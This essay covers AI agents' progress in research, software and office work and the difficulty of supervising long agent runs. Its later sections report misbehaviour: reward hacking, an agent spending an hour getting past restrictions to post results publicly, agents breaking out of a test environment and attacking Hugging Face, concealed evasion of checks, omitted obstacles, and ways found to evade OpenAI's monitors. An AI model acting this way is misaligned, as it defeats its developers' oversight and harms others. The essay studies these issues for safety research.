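A second test used research questions with no single score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when tabular data have changed. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional credits for chips and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's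 papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers criticised the drafts through dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

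The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, which may have made them harsher. Two papers are also a very small sample. But many of the human reviewers' criticisms matched those of the AI reviewers, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, they saw nearly all the same failures. The repeat makes it less likely that the harness or one weak model caused the failures.

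### Do the two sets of results conflict?

These results conflict less than they seem to. METR and OpenAI studied companies where people work with agents, while the other two tests left agents on their own. A good researcher can choose the question, insist on a proper dataset and abandon a dead end on the first day, which would prevent many of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe. Anthropic's staff also had newer, unreleased models. These may have better judgement, although Hong's November results suggest that the latest public models still fall short on Epoch AI's research tasks.

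Agents also do much better when progress can be measured by a number. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting eight days, on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Kirgis and colleagues list Prime Intellect's work on the speedrun among the cases where agents beat a human baseline. Prime Intellect is not convinced that methods from such contests would work in full-scale training. AECI also measures performance on well-specified tasks, so it may rise quickly even while agents remain poor at choosing what to study.

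The results are harder to reconcile once forecasters extend the trend. Agents that only carry out instructions can make research several times faster, but with each further gain, the human part becomes a larger share of the remaining work. To keep accelerating research, agents have to take over choosing questions and checking results, the tasks at which they were weakest in both tests. Davidson's change of mind reflects this. After METR's study, he was much more inclined to expect full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately more inclined to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. He now considers the first link much stronger than he had thought and the third only slightly stronger. He thinks part of the recent progress came from a period when improvements were unusually easy to find, for example through reinforcement learning.

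AI companies could measure the first two links directly. To measure the first, they could extend METR's pilot to whole research projects. Some teams would use the newest agents and others year-old ones, all with the same amount of computing power, and reviewers who did not know which agents a team had used would judge the results. To measure the second, companies could give teams with identical agents different amounts of computing power. With Cotra's equal weights for labour and computing power, halving a team's computing power should cut its pace by 29%. If labour's weight is one third, the cut should be 37%. These figures are close enough that a company would need many teams, or several years of its own records, to distinguish them.

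Testing the third link requires a long record of how much effort each improvement took. Anthropic and OpenAI may already have such records but do not publish them. Outsiders can still track the overall pace if METR or another evaluator keeps measuring unreleased models with the same tests. Cotra's extrapolation implies that progress should be well above twice the old rate during 2027, even without faster growth in chips. If agents do most of the research by the end of that year and the pace is still only double the old rate, the loop will have helped to sustain progress without making it explode.

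## Which kinds of work have agents reached so far?

Agents have gone furthest in software. They also do substantial work in mathematics and security research. In law, finance and customer service they mostly produce material for people to check, and they have barely started on physical work. This roughly matches the order Ball expected, with easily checked work such as software first. But programmers also work entirely on computers, earn good salaries and need no licence, so the lead in software does not show which of these properties matters.

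### Software

A program can compile and test new code within minutes, but code that passes may still not be good enough to keep. Anthropic told US regulators that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. For the second quarter, Anthropic had reported 8 times as much as in 2021–2024. The definitions may differ, but such a large jump in one quarter suggests that the volume of code is a poor measure of useful work.

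Large software rewrites give a better idea of what agents can do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from another programming language to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with agents. The engineer estimated the AI bill at about $120,000, enough to pay one engineer for 20 weeks at $150 an hour, and thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

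Agents are unusually well suited to rewriting existing programs because they can check the new version against the old one by running both on the same input and comparing the results. A new product has no earlier version to check against, and people still have to decide what it should do.

Controlled trials show much smaller gains, though with older tools. In METR's first trial, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

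| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

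Suppose a developer has equally long tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The true saving is 35%, but if the developer submits only the tasks with the smaller saving, the trial will measure only 10%.

Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing tasks and developers using deliberately generous assumptions, and still estimated a speed-up of only about 20%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but this trial cannot show by how much.

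### Mathematics and security research

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof written in its formal language. The LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The same kind of checking works for software. Anthropic announced in October that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Proving one operating-system kernel correct had earlier taken 20 person-years.

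People still choose which statements are worth proving. A checker can confirm that a program never crashes on inputs up to a certain size, but people have to decide whether users need a guarantee for larger ones. People also have to understand the results, and keeping up with them has become harder. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its last two editions and lists 1,665 for 2027. It now asks for a video in which an author explains the work.

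Security research offers the best evidence for Ball's argument, because finding a flaw and fixing it differ mainly in how hard they are to check. An agent can prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it on a test machine. A fix has to remove the flaw without breaking anything users rely on, and a maintainer usually has to judge whether it does. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. Fixes have lagged far behind. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Some of those reports were probably recent, and many maintainers are volunteers, so the difficulty of checking may explain only part of the backlog.

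### Customer service, finance, law and medicine

The most detailed recent evidence on office work comes from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including law firms, hedge funds, manufacturers and trucking companies. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose a varied set of companies and did not try to represent the whole economy. The examples below come from a long account on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026).

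In **customer service**, software can confirm that a refund went through, but finding out whether the customer was satisfied takes longer. Nine of the 58 companies had cut outsourcing contracts, many of them overseas, in areas like customer service, software development and legal work. Outsourced work may be easier to hand to agents because a contract already spells out what the supplier must deliver. But companies still depend on human support staff. One equipment manufacturer used AI to translate its product's interface into ten languages, then dropped the feature because it had nobody to help customers in those languages.

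Ball had expected some US states to require companies to offer a human alternative to automated customer service. He suspected the resulting jobs would mostly go to call centres in developing countries. The cuts to overseas contracts so far suggest otherwise, though the interviews do not show how many of the lost jobs were in call centres.

**Finance** includes both work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. A program can check whether two sets of accounts match, but a forecast may look sound until events prove it wrong. One financial company cut more than 100 overseas contractors who worked on data and software. At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated forecast relied on outdated assumptions.

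**Legal work** done by AI needs a lawyer to review it. At one law firm, AI can write first drafts of some documents that junior lawyers used to write from scratch. Junior and senior lawyers there now review the drafts together, so that the juniors still learn to tell good work from bad. At another firm, two partners asked an assistant who used AI how his letters had become better than his colleagues'. GPT-6.2 still fails most of the realistic legal tasks that Todd cites, but a draft that needs correcting may still save a lawyer time.

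In **medicine**, the work people bring to Claude seems to be brief, though Anthropic's usage data provide only a hint of this. Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations to occupations in the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. That looks more like asking quick questions than delegating long tasks. A doctor still has to examine the patient, and the effect of a treatment may take months to appear.

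### Laboratories and factories

In science, agents mostly help with the work done on a computer. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. The scientists surveyed thought coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

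AI can sometimes help shorten experiments, which Ball expected to slow science down. With Claude's help, Anthropic's researchers worked out the structure of a vault, a large hollow protein particle, that they had built in bacteria-like cells. 金融界 reports that they also cut the particles' purification time from about three days to 90 minutes. Not every laboratory step will shrink like this, because cells still need time to grow.

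Factory work is often easy to check, because a camera can show whether the right part is in the box. In a proof of concept that Google DeepMind announced in November, a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that rate applied to each part, a line packing 1,000 parts a day would need help about 40 times. General-purpose language models are less reliable. When Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had them control a simulated humanoid, the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Factories must also buy robots, install them and keep them from injuring people, while a software company can start another coding agent in seconds.

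### Ability has spread faster than use

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found in the third quarter that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The share of businesses can be lower than the share of employees because most businesses are small and each counts equally. Neither survey separates long-running agents from chatbots, but the share of businesses that give agents tasks lasting hours must be smaller than the share that use any AI.

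Claude's usage is concentrated in a few occupations. Computing and mathematical work makes up roughly 30% of usage but 4% of US employment. Transport, food preparation and construction each make up a much smaller share of usage than of employment. But the range of tasks is broadening. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic on Claude's website in the three months to February 2026.

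McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%, despite wider use. The effect may have grown within that 37%, and some savings may have gone to customers through lower prices. Still, Kapoor and colleagues would expect a flat share during a year of rapid technical progress if organisations determine how quickly AI produces economic gains.

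The interviews suggest several reasons for the lag, and the amount of human attention that agents' output requires seems especially important. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees at other companies complained about colleagues who used Claude to write long instructions in seconds and left everyone else to work out what the instructions meant.

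Reliability is part of the same problem, because people would not need to read all of the output if they could trust it. At one company, an agent checked documents against the company's approval rules. Managers hoped this would double the reviewers' output and cut the next year's planned hiring by more than 90%. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, but others still take more than ten. Managers have struggled to persuade reviewers to accept twice the workload and have considered offering gift cards as an incentive.

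Employees may also have little reason to help. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output and 19% cut its costs, but only 7% directly benefited employees. One executive found that staff hid how much time they saved because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs.

Integrating AI also takes time. Companies tended to get more from it when they reorganised jobs around it, and some built shared data stores so that sales and operations staff could query company data. Building software has become cheaper than maintaining it. A large law firm considered using AI to build its own recruitment tracker, but decided that a commercial one at $30 to $100 a month would cost less than maintaining its own.

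The interviews are weaker evidence about liability and regulation. Anthropic interviewed only Claude customers, which excludes any hospital or bank that avoided Claude for legal reasons. These obstacles could therefore be large in medicine even though they seem minor in this study.

### Are employers hiring fewer young people?

Ball worried more about junior hiring than about mass layoffs, and the evidence so far fits that worry. In the study of 58 companies, two thirds said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described eliminating someone's job. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) adds that about a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned. Most came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

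Interviews cannot show what would have happened without AI, and managers may find AI a more flattering explanation than weak sales. Payroll data don't depend on managers' explanations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. If young people's employment had grown by 10% in less exposed occupations, this would mean a fall of about 8% in exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

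The study controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm, such as a drop in sales. The result also held without technology companies and without jobs that can be done remotely, so neither a technology slump nor offshoring easily explains it. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of assisting people. This strengthens the case for AI as a cause, but employers may also have cut junior jobs in those occupations for other reasons. The records end in September 2025 and mostly cover a period when agents could not yet do tasks of several hours, so chatbots are a more likely cause of any effect than agents.

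Two other studies found no clear effect on total employment. Anthropic measured exposure by what people use Claude for, and found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. It did find signs that hiring of young workers had slowed, by an average of 14%, but TechInformed notes that this result was barely statistically significant and that some young people may have kept their old jobs or gone back to school. Official unemployment figures would exclude students who weren't looking for work.

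*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared changes in 321 occupations before and after 2023. Real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the others, with no detectable effect on employment. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted employment much more than pay.

The employment results may differ because data on whole occupations can hide a fall among young workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold a tenth of an occupation's jobs, a 16% fall in their employment reduces the total by only 1.6%, which annual data could easily miss. The wage result is harder to reconcile. Edlich and Slok found the largest effects among low-paid workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic, so a return to normal could look like an effect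 of AI.

Anthropic's hiring has changed more sharply. Since early 2025, the junior share of its technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and of its technical staff from 21% to 14%, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). But the company also tripled in size. If its technical departments tripled too, they now employ twice as many junior people as before. A famous, fast-growing company can also attract experienced staff who would not join an ordinary firm.

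Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a reason more closely tied to AI. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he says that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude can now do much of that work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers have questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the figures shortly before an expected stock-market listing. A company that sells agents benefits if people believe they can replace staff.

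Elsewhere, more employers have predicted job cuts than have made them. In McKinsey's previous survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the latest one, 14% said it had (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*). Payroll records from 2026 would be a better test of agents' effects. If agents are causing the decline in junior hiring, it should have steepened as they improved, and it should be larger in software than in law.

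### What best predicts the order?

The table compares the main explanations. Its ratings are rough, and conditions vary within each field.

| Work | Can a program check it cheaply? | Is it all on a computer? | Do rules or licences restrict it? | How far have agents got? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Mostly | Yes | Rarely | Write most of the code at some companies |
| Formal proofs | Yes | Yes | No | Solve major open problems |
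| Finding security flaws | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Find flaws faster than people can fix them |
| Reports and marketing | No | Yes | Rarely | Produce drafts for many users |
| Legal drafting | Only in part | Yes | Often | Produce drafts for lawyers to review |
| Laboratory experiments | Sometimes, after a wait | No | Sometimes | Help with analysis and methods |
| Packing car parts | Yes | No | Safety rules | Work in trials |

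The largest difference in agent use comes from whether the work is done on a computer. Agents are much more common in marketing than in packing car parts, even though packing is easier to check than a marketing campaign. The high use of AI in publishing isn't clear evidence for the same conclusion, because US statistics count software publishers in that industry.

How easily a program can check a task's results does not predict how many people use AI for it. Documents and reports are the most common result of work conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products, at 20%, and no program can easily judge most of them. Short drafts don't need a program to check them, because the user can read one in a minute. Ball's argument is about checks during training, whereas a user only needs checking the result to take less effort than doing the work.

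Checkability better predicts how long people can leave an agent alone. The jobs that agents have done with the least help, such as rewriting programs and proving theorems, mostly have reliable automatic checks. But the median conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, and only one human instruction in Claude Code. A blog post is no easier to check in Claude Code, so the product people use, and perhaps how much quality matters to them, must also affect what they delegate.

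Wages seem to be a weaker guide to where agents are used. People do use more computing power on better-paid work, as conversations about work in the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. But management is well paid and accounts for only 4% of sessions, compared with 7% of US employment. Regulation does not keep agents out of law firms, because a lawyer can take responsibility for the final document. It may limit their use more in medicine, but the available usage data cannot separate its effect from that of the need to see patients in person.

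Ball's order therefore fits long tasks done entirely on computers best. Factory robotics is the clearest exception, since agents have arrived late even though results are easy to check. Report writing and marketing are exceptions of the opposite kind, because people widely adopted AI for them before anyone could reliably grade the results.

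## Are agents harder to supervise on longer tasks?

An agent that works alone for days has many more chances to go wrong before anyone looks. This makes longer tasks harder to supervise even if the agent behaves as it does on short ones. It is much less certain whether agents also behave worse as a run goes on, because few researchers have measured this. The evidence about the effects of training is better, and in one large training run, reinforcement learning made a model's honesty depend more on what it predicted its grader would reward.

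### More actions between checks

Suppose each action has a small chance *q* of being one the user would object to, such as deleting a file the user wanted to keep. In a run of *n* actions, the chance of at least one is

$$P=1-(1-q)^n$$

| Actions in the run | *q* = 1 in 1,000 | *q* = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 18% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 18% |

Cutting *q* tenfold only offsets a tenfold increase in run length. If runs lengthen as fast as METR's time horizons, developers have to cut *q* about tenfold every year to keep the risk per run constant.

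At the same error rate per action, one run of 2,000 actions and a hundred runs of 20 contain the same number of bad actions on average. But a person who checks the result of each short run has a hundred chances to catch a problem before the agent builds on it. If people review only the finished work, a mistake at a random point goes unnoticed for half the run on average, which is half an hour in a one-hour run and three and a half days in a week-long one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says this delay also makes harm difficult to trace to its cause. If an agent takes needless risks but still finishes the task, testing the result will not reveal them.

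It is rarely practical to read the full transcript of a long run. The 200-turn run from the earlier cost example contains 400,000 tokens, or about 300,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 20 hours to read it, or five hours to read just the quarter that the model wrote. Most users will rely on the agent's own summary instead.

Agents can also lose rules during a long task. *The Horizon Gap* points out that compaction may drop a safety rule that has not come up yet, because the summary is written to help with the task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at retaining instructions on long rollouts.

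On a longer task, an agent also has more time to look for ways around obstacles, including reward hacking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists examples of reward hacking in current models, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program and downplaying problems in a report.

### The case that long runs are easier to watch

Longer tasks leave a longer record, which can give a monitor more chances to catch an agent misbehaving. If an agent needs 20 actions to do something forbidden, and a monitor has an independent 10% chance of noticing each one, the monitor will catch at least one of them 88% of the time.

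That calculation assumes the monitor has a new chance to catch the agent with every action, which fails if each action looks harmless by itself. OpenAI describes an agent that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After an automatic check blocked it, the agent disguised what it was doing. It said in its comments to the user and in its reasoning that it meant to avoid the check, so a monitor that read the whole run could have caught it. OpenAI has since built a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it.

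Longer runs are also more likely to be interrupted by a false alarm. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 would interrupt 86% of runs with 2,000 actions. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to interrupt people less. Monitoring also has a compute cost of 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

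The record is less useful if the model's written reasoning does not reflect what it is doing. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on such reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their written reasoning, and that models can complete some complex tasks without writing any.

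The other half of the optimistic case is that newer models misbehave less per task, but the evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Such omissions matter more on long runs, where the user may read only the final report. Mowshowitz, quoting the system card, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, so its better behavior in simulated workplaces may not fully carry over to real ones.

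### Does behaviour get worse during a run?

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, discusses two ways to keep an agent working toward its objective: splitting a long objective into parts that are easier to supervise, and training the agent to stop and reassess its direction. No benchmark in the research it covers measures whether either method works over hours or days.

In the nearest thing to a direct measurement, misaligned emails between agents became less likely over time, contrary to the usual fear. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) had models run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and classified the 2,583 emails the models sent one another. About 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. The odds that an email contained any of these fell by roughly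 10% every 30 days, which would leave them at about a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year.

Some of that fall may come from agents dropping out, since the simulation removes any business that goes ten days without paying its fees. The agents also had no instructions about honesty, so the study cannot show whether agents forget such rules. The results do suggest that circumstances matter, since low stock multiplied the odds of a misaligned email by 1.58, and having received one multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65. Longer runs could therefore produce more misaligned emails by exposing agents to such circumstances, even if time alone has no effect. More successful models were no more honest than the others, which is another reason not to expect the problem to disappear as agents improve.

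A developer could run a fairly inexpensive experiment to measure how task length affects an agent's compliance with rules. It would state a rule once at the start of each run, then give the agent the same opportunity to break it after one, ten or fifty hours. In a second set of runs, the harness would repeat the rule every hour. If violations increased with time only in the runs without reminders, the agent would be forgetting the rule, which is fairly easy to fix. If they increased in both sets, there would be another cause, perhaps a change in the agent's goals during the task.

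### What models learn about their graders

Reward hacking is a behaviour, such as rigging a test, while reward seeking is a broader tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it thinks good behaviour scores well, which makes the tendency hard to detect.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to detect reward-seeking. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not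 finish without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Thinks graders reward finishing | Thinks graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With more training, the model's honesty came to depend on what it expected to score well. When it thought that graders rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the earlier one, so more training had not simply made it less honest. Before reading any of the documents, the late version broke the promise about as often as the copy that thought graders rewarded finishing.

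*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a test that tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports. The gap was also larger, as it should be if the method works, in a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to reward-hack. On a question of coding style, that model showed a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

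The result comes from one model family, and o3 is well over a year old. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained very differently, so both results may be right. Together, they suggest that reinforcement learning can produce reward seeking but does not always do so.

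Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model.

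Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 rollouts, split evenly among different kinds of task, and each kind has its own shortcut. With ten kinds of task, training can reinforce each shortcut in up to 1,000 rollouts. With 1,000 kinds, it can reinforce each shortcut in at most ten. In either case, the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000, provided that what the model learns on one task carries over to others.

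Doing the task honestly is also a general strategy, and it scores as well as reward seeking wherever the grader is accurate. Reward seeking scores higher only where the grader rewards something other than good work, as model graders often do on open-ended tasks. Developers cannot easily avoid this problem by training on a narrower range of tasks, because skills need varied training to transfer, and progress on week-long tasks probably depends on transfer.

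### What went wrong at OpenAI

OpenAI's first public account of trouble on long runs concerns a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one internal test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission. The model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions meant to prevent such a submission, then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them.

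Because only a limited group was using the model and its use was monitored, OpenAI could pause access, retrain the model to remember instructions better and add the monitor that reads whole runs. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all those they missed as low severity. Its low-severity category included a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop.

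OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026. The same day, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The new monitor may not have been watching those agents, because the account was about staff using one model and the shutdown affected training. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. It also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when METR's tests began.

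Kahn also describes a group of OpenAI's agents that broke out of a testing environment that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases show that persistence, which developers train for because it helps agents finish long tasks, can also lead an agent to keep trying to get past a barrier that its developer meant it to respect. They don't show that long runs make agents more harmful in general.

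### How developers have responded

After the shutdown, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

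A pause gives engineers time to repair a known fault without the model changing. It does much less to slow a company down, since other projects can use the idle chips, as they did when OpenAI restricted Astra in August. It also doesn't bind competitors. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the promise in February. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

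OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The earlier model needed an hour to get past its restrictions, so a 35-second halt would have been fast enough, but only if someone had noticed what the model was doing. A stop order also doesn't help with subtle errors in work that looks finished.

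**Safety cases** are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. To write a safety case, a company has to explain in advance why it considers a risk acceptable. But much of the evidence has to come from alignment tests, and a reward-seeking model may pass those because it expects good behaviour to score well.

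Both companies have also given outside assessors access to systems and records that the public never sees. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI has since closed one of the gaps METR found, and now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But both companies can keep some of what the assessors find from the public. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Redactions already limit what readers can check in METR's study of Anthropic's research pace.

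Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. This may be largely because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared Anthropic will be by then. Six weeks could be long enough to extend monitoring to more of Anthropic's agents or to test a model on longer runs, but probably not to find out whether a model behaves well only because it expects a grader to be watching.

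## Which policies fit which forecast?

In *Where We Are Headed*, Ball argued that good AI policy requires some idea of what kind of technology advanced AI will be, and that people who propose rules should explain theirs. The three forecasts raise different concerns. If agents spread through offices, lawmakers have to think about contracts and entry-level jobs. If agents speed up AI research and the gains compound, the most important events happen inside a few companies before they release anything. If institutions set the pace, lawmakers need to look at the hospitals, courts and regulators themselves.

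One reply is that good policy should work under several forecasts, since nobody knows which is right. Ball himself made this argument to Wiblin in September 2025, saying that early rules tend to lock a country into one path. He favoured measures that governments are unlikely to regret, such as transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. He also thinks that imposing a guess about the future on millions of people requires more confidence than betting on it privately.

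But choosing only policies that suit every forecast favours weak ones. Suppose a reporting duty is worth 3 units if AI research compounds and 1 if it does not, while a limit on automated research is worth 20 if it compounds and −5 if it does not. With these invented numbers, the limit has the higher expected value if the chance of compounding is above 26%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should support only the reporting duty.

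### Government access before release

In the United States this policy is formally voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

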